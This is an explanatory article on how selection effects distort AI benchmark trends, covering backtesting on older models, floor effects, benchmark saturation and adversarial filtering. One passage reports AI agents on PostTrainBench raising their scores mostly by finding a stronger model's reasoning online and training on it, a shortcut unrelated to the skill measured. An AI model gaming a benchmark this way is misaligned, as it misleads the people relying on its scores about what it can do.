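# Selection effects when AI capability benchmarks are built after the fact and run on older models

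## What does it mean to backtest a capability benchmark?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as exam questions with an answer key or programming problems with automatic checks. Researchers use benchmarks to compare AI models. People who want to know how fast AI is improving usually look at a chart of benchmark scores against model release dates. On many of these charts, the benchmark is newer than most of the models. Its builders wrote the tasks, ran them on models released years earlier, and plotted each score at the model's release date.

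A widely cited chart of this sort comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025), by researchers at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates what AI models can do. They ran 13 models on about 170 tasks, most of them from software work. The tasks range from guessing which of four files holds a password, which takes a person a few seconds, to speeding up a piece of trading software, which takes about eight hours. The timeline starts in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, but none of the tasks had been written at that time.

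The vertical axis of the chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) recalculates GPT-4's time horizon as about four minutes. According to Kwa and colleagues, the time horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 89 days for the period since 2024.

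At first the METR team had only tasks that take a person at least a minute, and results for nine models from 2023 and 2024. That was too little data for a trend, and models from before 2023 scored zero on all of those tasks. To extend the data back to 2019, the team wrote 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds.

GPT-2 could not attempt the longer tasks. A model works on these inside a scaffold, which is the prompts, tools and code that let it run as an agent, and GPT-2 can't take in enough text at once to use METR's scaffold. The team gave it zeros on these tasks because davinci-002, a far more capable model, had also scored zero, and they found that leaving the zeros out made almost no difference to the results. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3, so the team used davinci-002 as the nearest available model and plotted it at GPT-3's release date.

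The early points are good evidence that GPT-2 could answer some one-step questions about software, but weaker evidence of how fast ability has grown since 2019, because measuring that growth requires the short and long tasks to lie on a single scale. Kwa and colleagues noticed a jump in success rates at the one-minute mark, where one set of tasks ends and the other begins. However, they wrote the short tasks before seeing any model attempt them, and the trend from the longer tasks alone, projected backwards, roughly agrees with the early points. Still, someone choosing tasks in 2019 would have chosen different ones, and it is hard to know what trend those tasks would have shown.

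### Why researchers run new tests on old models

Backtesting exists because benchmarks become less useful as frontier models, those among the most capable at their release, improve. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. Builders who want a benchmark to last need its launch score, the best score any model gets on it at publication, to be well below the maximum.

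METR's own tasks are an example. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original time horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build new ones as models improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described how near-saturation made the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR's page of running measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, carried a notice that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use.

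A researcher who wants a long trend therefore has a problem with either test. The old one has years of results but cannot distinguish between the newest models. Its replacement can, but it launches with no past results, and a trend requires results from more than one date. Accumulating a long record takes years, and the new test may saturate first.

A backtest is a quick way to give a new benchmark a history by running it on models released before it existed. The term comes from finance, where traders test a strategy on past prices. METR estimates that evaluating one model takes one to two weeks of work or more, so testing a dozen old models would take some months and produce a history of several years. A prospective test is slower because researchers settle on the tasks and the analysis before the models they will test exist. A third option is a capability index, which estimates one number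 per model from its scores on many benchmarks and links old benchmarks to new ones through models tested on both.

### How ability turns into a score

Even a backtest with perfectly chosen tasks has a distortion built into it, because a score is not proportional to ability. Ho and colleagues use a standard S-shaped curve for the link:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's ability, D is the difficulty of the test, and a is the steepness of the curve. When ability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the score is 50%.

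Suppose a test has difficulty D = 3 and steepness a = 2. A model with ability 0 is three units below the difficulty, so its score is 1/(1 + exp(6)), or about a quarter of one percent. The table shows this score and two others, and how much one more unit of ability would add to each.

| Ability C | Score | Score with one more unit of ability | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (floor) | 0.25% | 1.8% | about 1.6 |
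| 3 (steep middle) | 50% | 88% | about 38 |
| 6 (ceiling) | 99.75% | 99.97% | about 0.2 |

The same improvement in ability raises the score by 38 points in the middle of the curve and by almost nothing at either end. On a test of 200 questions, one of the two weak models in the first row would average half a correct answer and the other between three and four, so one unlucky run could make them look identical. This is called the floor effect. Weak models all score near zero, which hides the differences between them. Ho and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's first two GPT models, which would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard math problems, although the second was much more capable. At the other end, the later OpenAI models o1 and o3 would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning.

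If ability rises by exactly one unit a year, starting from zero, the yearly scores on this test are 0.25%, 1.8%, 12%, 50%, 88%, 98% and 99.75%. A chart of these scores would show almost no change for a year, then a leap from 12% to 88% in two years, then a plateau. The acceleration and the slowdown both come from the test, since ability grew at the same rate the whole time.

One can try to undo this by inverting the formula, which gives C = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/a for a score s. This works well for mid-range scores, but at a score of exactly zero the logarithm has no finite value, so we can infer only that the model's ability is well below the test's difficulty. This is a problem for backtests because old models are the most likely to score zero. When they do, the early part of the trend depends on what the analyst assumes about their ability.

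Real tests depart from the formula in small ways. On multiple-choice questions with four options, guessing alone earns 25%, and mistakes in the answer key can keep the best models below 100%. Steepness matters more, and it reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty. A test that mixes easy and hard questions has a flatter curve and stays useful over a longer stretch of progress. If the steepness in the example were 0.5 instead of 2, a model of ability 0 would score 18% and a model of ability 6 would score 82%, neither of them near the floor or the ceiling. METR aimed for roughly this kind of range with tasks that take from one second to around 30 hours. Its time-horizon calculation uses the same S-shaped curve, but replaces C with the logarithm of the time horizon and D with the logarithm of the human time for a task.

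Some measures have no such floor, so even a poor model gets an informative score. One is log-perplexity, which OpenAI published for its own models in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) offered this record as a step towards a metric that developers could share and build safety standards on. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 (2022), all measured on one fixed body of text (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next, averaged over the text (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). Lower scores are better. A model that gives the right word a probability of one half scores 0.69 on that word, and one that gives it a probability of 1% scores 4.6.

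Cotra and Denain found that, on this measure, progress since early 2026 has been about seven times as fast as from 2022 through 2025. The floor cannot explain that increase. But someone still had to choose the text for the models to predict, which came from OpenAI's own code, and a different text might show a different change in the rate of progress. Raschka also points out that the number measures prediction, not success at tasks.

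### Where selection can enter

A selection effect is a distortion that arises when a rule connected with the result decides which cases we see. For example, the bad refrigerators of the 1960s were thrown out decades ago, so a person who judges by the ones that still run will conclude that manufacturers used to do better work. This kind of selection effect, which comes from counting only the cases that lasted, is called survivorship bias.

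For a backtested benchmark there are five points at which something similar can happen.

1. Which domains get a test. Builders prefer work that a program can score, and sometimes work that models already do fairly well. Most of METR's longer software tasks need no vision, and the reason that Kwa and colleagues give is that frontier models are relatively better with text.

2. Which questions go in. Some builders use adversarial filtering, which means keeping only the questions that a chosen reference model gets wrong. HellaSwag, a test of common sense from 2019, came about this way, and so did Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions from 2025.

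3. Which tests stay in use. Researchers stop running a test once it saturates, and they may also lose interest in one on which scores never move. A chart made from the tests still in circulation then has the refrigerator problem.

4. Which old models the testers rerun. Companies withdraw models, and testers have limited time. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models, and its page as of May 2026 named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the gaps.

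5. Which analysis the researchers report. From models released in 2024 alone, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of about three months. Adding 2023 gave about six months, and going back to 2019 gave about seven. They published all three figures. Someone who had tried all three and printed only the first would have left readers with a very different idea of the pace.

Part of the method avoids this problem. Nguyen and Fithian stress that release dates are used only to chart time horizons, not to calculate them, so the calculation does not assume the upward trend. But the choice of tasks does affect the estimates, because they formally define a time horizon relative to a particular pool of tasks. When METR enlarged its pool in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, though the models had not changed.

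Selection can make progress look faster or slower than it was, depending on the selection rule. If testers put an old model in a scaffold that it cannot use, its point drops and the trend line gets steeper. Leaving out a strong recent model makes the line flatter. Adversarial filtering can do both on a single chart, because it pushes the models available at launch and their predecessors towards the floor, which hides earlier progress and makes later gains look sudden. A rule may also shift every point by about the same factor and leave the pace unchanged. The choice of domain may have this effect, at least in part, since METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, at quite different absolute levels.

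## How do benchmarks get chosen, and which ones stay in use?

Several groups decide which benchmarks end up on a chart of AI progress. Test designers choose the tasks, other researchers decide whether to run the test, AI companies decide whether to report the results when they release a model, and the teams that train models decide whether to rely on the test in their daily work. Their reasons differ, but many depend on how models score.

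### Writing and launching a test

Benchmark developers want other people to accept their test, and this influences what they include. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, drew on standard tasks that researchers already used. For SuperGLUE, its 2019 successor, the developers asked the research community for proposals. Ruder's *Challenges and Opportunities in NLP Benchmarking* describes both approaches as ways of winning acceptance. GLUE's method leaves out any kind of work for which nobody has yet built a dataset.

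The usual advice is to build benchmarks on which the best models do as badly as possible at launch. Ofir Press, co-creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, wants authors to imagine tests on which current systems would get "-200% at launch" (quoted in Chen's *State of Benchmarks*). He means questions so hard that models would still get zero after becoming three times better. Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, compares a good benchmark to the small automatic checks that programmers write for their code, which fail until the code works. SWE-bench was similarly mostly unsolved in May 2024, when the leading system solved 12.5% of its tasks and the runner-up 3.8%.

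*AutoBencher* (2024) turned the advice into a procedure. It uses a language model to search for datasets that cover important subjects, rank models in a new way, and are difficult for existing models. ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles, is about as hard for the models tested as a benchmark can be. Every model in its published results scored 0% on a single attempt. ZeroBench also includes 334 easier subquestions, which do separate the models, and the best model answered about 24% of them.

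A test with low scores at launch stays useful for longer, but it is less useful for backtesting because older models will mostly score at the floor.

Shashwat Goel raises a different objection in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* (2026), arguing that once a test becomes popular, developers will find the easiest way to raise the score, which may have little to do with the skill in the test's name. For example, a model can answer at least half of the questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of image understanding, without seeing the images. PostTrainBench gives an AI agent ten hours on one chip to improve small language models, and people read its scores as progress towards AI that improves itself. According to Goel, the leading agents mostly find a stronger model's written reasoning online and train the small model on it, which could not work for a developer whose model is already the strongest.

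Goel recommends that benchmark creators optimize a system for their own test before launch and keep the test only if the score stays low. Goel also warns that discarding the questions a current model gets right can make later scores rise faster than ability. Still, Goel's disagreement with Press is fairly narrow. Both want hard tests, and Goel notes that Press's guide discusses shortcuts in a closing section that readers tend to overlook.

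### Finding users

Most new benchmarks never attract many users. For *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) gathered 3,765 language and image processing benchmarks, with record scores from 2008 to mid-2021. Their source was Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of AI benchmark results. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks, or 51%, had results from three or more dates. The most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% combined. However, Ott and colleagues estimated that the site held only about a third of all record-setting results, so some benchmarks that seem little used probably had more users than the count shows.

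Ott and colleagues compared 20 heavily used datasets with 20 that had few users. Of the popular datasets, 35% had their own public leaderboard, compared with none of the others, and 50% had a first or last author from a leading company or university, compared with 20% of the others. The popular datasets also tended to cover more kinds of task. Selection on features like these need not distort a trend, because having an author from a famous university has no obvious connection with how fast scores on a test rise.

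Some benchmarks also become popular because of how models score on them. Wei observes in *Successful language model evals* that a test usually succeeds after a big paper reports some victory on it. GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, became standard when researchers showed that models did much better on it if they wrote out their reasoning first. Wei, who created two fairly popular tests, also offers to run new ones on other people's models, explaining, "If their model does well, they'll like the eval and promote it." A test on which nobody's model does well has fewer people to promote it. Tests on which scores once jumped are therefore probably overrepresented among those most researchers have heard of.

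Ott and colleagues also sorted the record scores by the shape of their curve over time. Of 1,079 curves, 460 kept growing, 378 came close to their final value early and then flattened, and 241 stayed flat and then jumped. The second group is the basis for their conclusion that a large fraction of benchmarks quickly neared saturation. But a curve can also flatten because people lose interest in the test, and they could not separate the two causes. They also needed at least five record scores spread over a year or more to draw a curve. Only 654 benchmarks, about 17% of the total, had enough, so we don't know what shape the other 83% would have shown.

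### What companies print

By 2025, AI companies' announcements had largely replaced academic papers as the place where the public learned how good a model was. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026), in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, recorded every benchmark that 11 major developers mentioned in the announcements of 139 model releases that year. They found 231 benchmarks, of which 146 (63%) were each mentioned by only one developer and 89 (39%) appeared in only one release. The most common, the math competition AIME 2025, appeared in 47% of the announcements they analyzed, the tenth most common in about 25%, and the fifteenth in 16%.

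A chart comparing models from several companies needs a test that all of the models took. For most of the 231 benchmarks, the announcements don't include scores for every model, so whoever draws the chart must either choose one of the few widely used tests or run a backtest.

A developer can also leave out a test that makes its model look bad. Chen points out that OpenAI reported a score on SWE-bench Verified, a revised version of SWE-bench, for GPT-5.2, but not for GPT-5.2-Codex, a version specialized for programming, a week later. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave a score of 99.9% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reported that the foundation that runs the benchmark also recorded 62.7% for the same model with its standard software, and that OpenAI gave no result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable work.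 An omission doesn't prove that the missing score was bad. But if developers omit bad scores more often than good ones, a history assembled from their announcements will overstate how well models scored, and it will also overstate how fast scores improved if the practice has become more common.

Developers also increasingly write the tests themselves. Baack and colleagues counted 36 benchmarks that a developer had at least partly created and then used on its own models, and more than half of these dated from 2025. Quality seems to have less influence on which benchmarks companies report. In July 2025, an outside review found that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it examined in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research, but more than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after the review.

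### What training teams look for

Teams that train models use benchmarks to make many small decisions, such as which web pages to train on. Because they can't afford to train a large model for each decision, they train small models and compare their scores. A test on which every small model scores zero is useless for this, so these teams look for nearly the opposite of what Press recommends.

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) explain in *The FineWeb Datasets* how they chose benchmarks while building a large collection of web text for training. To compare ways of filtering the text, they trained models that were identical apart from the data. The models had 1.71 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. For each version of the data, they trained two models on different random samples. A benchmark had to give these two models nearly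 the same score, since otherwise luck could hide the filter's effect. Scores also had to rise steadily, or almost steadily, during training, so that the result of a comparison wouldn't depend on when training stopped. Finally, models of this size had to score better than random guessing. Penedo and colleagues chose eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag, WinoGrande and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

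*FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual version, quantified these criteria. It measured steady improvement by the rank correlation between training step and score, and noise by comparing four models trained from different random starting points. It also considered requiring that the models' ranking stay the same during training, but found no reliable cut-off and used this measure only for information.

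*FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a Finnish test suite, used the same kinds of check, and 15 of 25 task versions passed in one of the set-ups. For five sets of questions, one format passed and the other failed. The same questions could therefore be kept or dropped depending on whether the model had to pick from a list of options or only had to assign a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong ones.

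Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, put the preference into a single ratio:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few scores during training / their average

The signal comes from a group of models trained with similar computing power. If their scores range from 40% to 50% and average 45%, the signal is 10/45, or 0.22. If one model's score varies by half a percentage point near the end of training, the noise is 0.5/45, or 0.011, and the signal-to-noise ratio is 20. On a much harder test, the same models might score between 2% and 3% and average 2.5%, with the same half-point variation. The signal would then be 0.4, the noise 0.2, and the ratio only 2.

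Heineman and colleagues tested whether the ratio matters, using models trained on 25 different datasets. For each benchmark, they checked how often the ranking of two small models matched the ranking of two larger ones trained on the same two datasets. Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well, but the ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with the share of rankings that matched.

They then used the ratio to filter MMLU, ranking its subjects and adding them one at a time, starting with the best. The top 16 subjects had a better ratio than the whole test, and the full procedure improved the share of correct predictions by 2.6%. Some of this filtering removes bad questions. Other researchers had found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and 10 of those subjects were also among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But the filter would also remove a sound set of questions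 that small models can't yet answer.

Changing how hard tests are scored can keep some of them in use. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a measure of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which can improve long before the model gets anything right. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, this raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 2.0 to 41.8.

Training teams have good reasons to select tests this way, since their aim is to choose between datasets, not to chart the history of AI. But the surviving tests can mislead people who treat them as a record of progress, because they survived partly because scores on them rise smoothly. A test can also satisfy both norms at different ages. HellaSwag was built in 2019 to be too hard for the models of the day, and five years later Penedo and colleagues chose it because it worked so well on small ones.

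### How many tests are saturated?

The most systematic recent count comes from Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, who examined 60 text benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its top models are too close to tell apart and are near the highest score anyone has reached. Their index uses the best score on the test, s1, the fifth-best, s5, and the number of questions, n:

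SE = √[(s1(1 − s1) + s5(1 − s5)) / √n]

R = (s1 − s5) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE estimates how far apart two scores could be by chance. When the gap between the best and fifth-best models is small compared with SE, the index is close to 1. On a 10,000-question test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 88%, the index is about 0.82. If the fifth-best scores 80% instead, the index falls to about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues found 29 benchmarks with an index of 0.7 or more, which they call high or very high saturation.

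That count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. The standard formula divides by the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by its square root so that a few enormous tests don't dominate the results. This makes the test with 10,000 questions count as if it had 100. With the standard formula, the index in the first example drops from 0.82 to practically zero. When they tried the standard formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation categories, although the ranking of the benchmarks changed little. The index also uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so a benchmark on which five models were all stuck at 30% would count as saturated. The study is therefore more reliable for comparing benchmarks than for claiming that about half are saturated.

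Age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released within the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but this difference alone was not statistically significant. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because having more questions reduces the standard error, which lowers the saturation index even if the scores are the same.

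Several features meant to protect tests from saturation made no clear difference. Tests with secret questions were about as saturated as public ones, although the sample had only four of them. Tests with open-ended answers were no less saturated than multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked less saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which probably explains the difference. Tests written by experts did seem to last longer than others of a similar age.

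To build their sample, Akhtar and colleagues started with the 190 benchmarks mentioned in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, added some highly cited tests and others to fill gaps in types of test, and required an up-to-date leaderboard. These criteria leave out tests that saturated early and disappeared, which makes saturation look rarer than it is. They also leave out new, hard tests that few developers have reported yet, which makes saturation look more common. There is no good way to tell from the sample which omission has the larger effect.

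### From launch to retirement

Individual histories give a better sense of the speed. The table compares an early score on five well-known tests with a later one.

| Benchmark | Early score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | about 70 (April 2018) | 88.4 (July 2019) | 15 |
| SuperGLUE | about 71 (May 2019) | 90.3 (January 2021) | 20 |
| MMLU | 43.9% (September 2020) | 86.4% (March 2023) | 30 |
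| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 13 |

The human score on GLUE was 87.1, and models passed it about a year after the benchmark launched. Its replacement, SuperGLUE, had a human score of 89.8, which models passed in early 2021. The MMLU figures are for GPT-3 and GPT-4, and GPT-3 already scored noticeably above the 25% expected from guessing.

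Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath. henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no AI had solved. The final score comes from a revised version of the tier, so the first and final scores in that row don't cover exactly the same problems.

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., October 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The benchmark is far from saturated, but its scores have reached the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

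The early scores in the table fall from about 70 to 2.5, as one would expect if authors have been following Press's advice. But these tests are famous partly because models have mastered them or are now doing so. According to Chen, ARC-AGI-1, an earlier version of the puzzle benchmark, stayed hard for models for five years.

A benchmark rarely has an official end; people just stop running it. Wei recalls that researchers dropped GLUE and SuperGLUE when it became hard to show big gains on them. Wei gave up Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, because when GPT-4 got one "wrong", the mistake was more likely to be in the answer key.

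Different groups of developers also stop reporting a benchmark at different times. Baack and colleagues found that, in the 2025 announcements, MMLU ranked 35th in popularity among closed models but first among fully open-source ones. The strongest models were mostly closed, so anyone who extends the MMLU record using announcements alone will increasingly plot weaker models, and progress will seem to slow.

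Some maintainers revise a benchmark to keep it in use. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), which presents a benchmark for AI teamwork, lists 36 tasks as candidates for replacement because they do little to help rank the models. Of these, 28 were passed by at least 95% of entries and 8 by at most 5%.

In August 2024, the best agents scored 20% on SWE-bench. That month, OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* reported that some SWE-bench tasks might be impossible, and that the company had worked with the benchmark's developers on a corrected release. By late 2025, three leading models scored between 78% and 81% on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A chart that joins these scores to the older ones shows too large a rise, because removing tasks that nobody could solve raises every model's score.

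## What happens when questions are chosen because current models fail them?

Correcting SWE-bench raised every model's score, but adversarial filtering lowers scores at launch because builders drop the questions that current models get right. Part of the later rise in scores could therefore happen even if models never improved.

### How the method works

Adversarial filtering goes back to *SWAG* (2018), a benchmark of 113,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday events. A model reads the caption of a video clip and picks the most likely next event from four endings. One ending is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. *SWAG* kept wrong endings that fooled a group of fairly simple programs, and the best models at the time scored below 60%. BERT, which Google released soon afterwards, scored over 86%, almost as well as people.

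In *HellaSwag* (2019), Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues investigated this jump. When they hid the caption and showed BERT only the four endings, it still picked the right one about 75% of the time. Most of its success therefore came from recognizing machine-written text, which takes no common sense. They built a harder test with a better writer and a better filter:

1. OpenAI's first GPT model writes a large number of wrong endings for each passage.
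2. The builders split the passages at random into two parts. On one part, they train BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, to tell real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the other part, they replace the wrong endings that BERT-Large spots easily with ones that it finds harder.
4. They split the passages again and repeat the process until BERT-Large's accuracy stops falling.
5. People check the results and throw out any machine-written ending that seems realistic.

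The last step, human checking, mattered a great deal. On the questions from video captions, filtering had pushed BERT-Large down to 25.5%, about chance, but people scored only 60%. Many of the "wrong" endings were reasonable. After several rounds of human checks, people scored 94% on these questions and BERT-Large about 52%. On the whole test, BERT-Large scored 47.3% and people 95.6%. BERT-Large still did better than any other model, even though it had been used as the filter.

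### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) filtered whole questions for *Humanity's Last Exam*, rather than answer options as in HellaSwag. They asked experts around the world for very hard academic questions with short, checkable answers, and tried each question on several models when it was submitted. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model failed it. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model answered correctly, since that model might have guessed.

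Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions, which then went to human reviewers. The final version has 2,500. When Phan and colleagues ran models on it, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%.

Those four models scored above zero even though all of them had helped to filter the questions. Phan and colleagues explain that a model's answers vary from run to run, and that they chose not to keep filtering until no lucky answers remained. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress, and that nobody knows how low the models' true ability on these questions is.

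Scores have since risen far above that range. When *Nature* published the benchmark in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 38.3% and GPT-5 25.3%, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Later, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard* ranked Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Claude Fable 5.2, first at 55.5%. That figure covers only the 2,158 questions without images.

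### Why scores rebound

Filtering alone can produce a rise. Suppose a model has an expected score of 50% on a pool of 1,000 questions, some of which it solves almost every time, some half the time and some rarely. The builder runs the model once and keeps the questions it fails.

| Chance of solving each question | Questions in the pool | Expected failures, which the builder keeps | Kept questions solved on a second run |
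|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 30 | 27 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 270 | 27 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 154 |

The builder records a score of 0% on the 500 kept questions, because failing them was the condition for keeping them. But if the same model tries them again, it should solve 154, or 30.8%. An equally able new model that finds the same questions easy and hard should also score 30.8%. A plot of the old model's recorded 0% and the new model's 30.8% would show a gain of about 31 points with no change in ability.

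Statisticians call this regression to the mean. When we pick cases because of an extreme result that was partly luck, their next result tends to be less extreme. Students who just failed an exam will, on average, do somewhat better on a similar one the next day, even if none of them study.

The calculation assumes that a model's two attempts at a question are independent once we account for how hard the question is for that model. If the model instead gives the same answer every time, it always solves 500 of the questions in the pool and never solves the other 500, and the rerun score stays at 0%.

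A new model's score depends on how many of the old model's failures it shares. If it fails on exactly the same questions, it also scores 0%. If it is equally able but its failures are unrelated to the old model's, it scores 50% on the kept questions, as it would on the full pool. Goel warns that in this extreme case, a builder who keeps the 30% of questions that a model misses should expect a new model of the same ability to score 70% on a benchmark where the first model scored 0%. Goel adds that real models do share failures, so the actual increase will be smaller.

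The rebound was much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam. The four filter models scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the final test, so most of their failures repeated. Some of those points weren't a rebound, because the rules allowed multiple-choice questions that one of the models had answered correctly. Using several models as filters also reduces the rebound. In the example above, if the builder kept only the questions that the model failed six times in a row, the expected score on a seventh try would fall from 30.8% to 11.5%, but only about 166 questions would be left.

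Two models that weren't used in the filtering also scored low. Grok 2 scored 3.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% on the questions without images. If the filter models had failed mostly because of weaknesses specific to them, we would expect other models of similar ability to do clearly better, and these two didn't. The questions seem to have been hard for almost every model of the time.

### What filtering does to a trend

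A careful tester reruns the filter model on the finished benchmark and plots the new score, not the zero from the filtering stage. This avoids the crudest form of the error, but the choice of questions still distorts the trend.

We can see how by adding two models to the example. An older model solves the three kinds of question with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.03, and a newer one solves them with probabilities 0.98, 0.9 and 0.5. As before, we assume that luck on one try is independent of luck on another.

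| Model | Score on the full pool | Score on the kept questions |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 26.9% | 13.2% |
| Filter model, run again | 50.0% | 30.8% |
| Newer model | 80.4% | 68.9% |

On the full pool, the second step is about 1.3 times as large as the first (30 points against 23). On the kept questions, it is more than twice as large (38 points against 18), so a reader of that chart could easily conclude that AI progress sped up around the launch date. The chart looks even stranger if the analyst plots the filter model's original score, because the older model is then at 13%, the better filter model at 0%, and the next model at 69%.

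The size of these effects depends on the numbers in the example, and the rebound would be smaller in a pool with few questions of medium difficulty. Still, Kwa and colleagues at METR list this kind of selection among the drawbacks of existing benchmarks.

### Whether the filter model gets a fair score

A filter can also be unfair to a particular model. Phang, Chen and colleagues measured this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), using 18 language models and four existing datasets. They used each model in turn as the filter. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal representation of the text, removed the questions that most of the classifiers got right, and repeated the process on the remaining questions. Then they tested all 18 models on each filtered set.

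Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for almost every model. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, where chance is about 33%.

The ranking of the models also changed with the choice of filter. All but the weakest models fell several places when they were used as the filter, and none rose. Some of the reshuffling was noise, since the scores were now close together, but noise alone would have moved some of the filter models up.

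Phang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ANLI, whose questions people wrote to fool a particular model. RoBERTa-Large scored clearly below chance in the two rounds aimed at it. BERT-Large came first on HellaSwag, an apparent exception because the test was filtered against that model. However, BERT-Large was well ahead of most of its rivals, and human checks had removed some of the endings that fooled it.

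Filtering can distort a history of progress because the filter model is usually one of the best available, so its score sits where readers look for the start of the recent trend. If that score is too low, the next model from the same company will appear to have improved more than it did. An analyst can check for this by redrawing the trend without the filter models. Phang and colleagues suggest filtering with a varied group of models instead of one. Humanity's Last Exam did roughly this, although its filters came from only three companies.

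### Why wrong answer keys collect in filtered tests

In two of the datasets, five people had labeled each question. Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filter model, the more these people disagreed about the answers to the questions it left in. Some of these questions may be difficult, but others may be ambiguous or have the wrong answer in the key.

A question with a wrong answer key will nearly always pass the filter, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 questions in a pool have wrong keys, and the filter model's answer matches the wrong key 2% of the time. The model is then marked wrong on 49 of the 50. If it solves 60% of the 950 sound questions, it fails the other 380, and questions with wrong keys make up 49 of the 429 kept, or 11%. If it solves 90%, it fails only 95 sound questions, and the share with wrong keys rises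 to 49 of 144, or 34%.

Filtering the same pool of questions with a better model therefore leaves a test with a larger share of wrong answer keys. If 34% of the keys are wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score only about 66%, so the scores would not show the last part of earlier models' progress towards perfection.

We can apply the same arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, where about 19% of attempts got past the models. If 5% of attempts had wrong answer keys and nearly all of those got through, about a quarter of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers would have had wrong keys. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true share, and contributors may have tried several versions of the same question. Reviewers were supposed to catch such errors, but they had only a few minutes for each question and didn't have to check the answer fully, according to The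 Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

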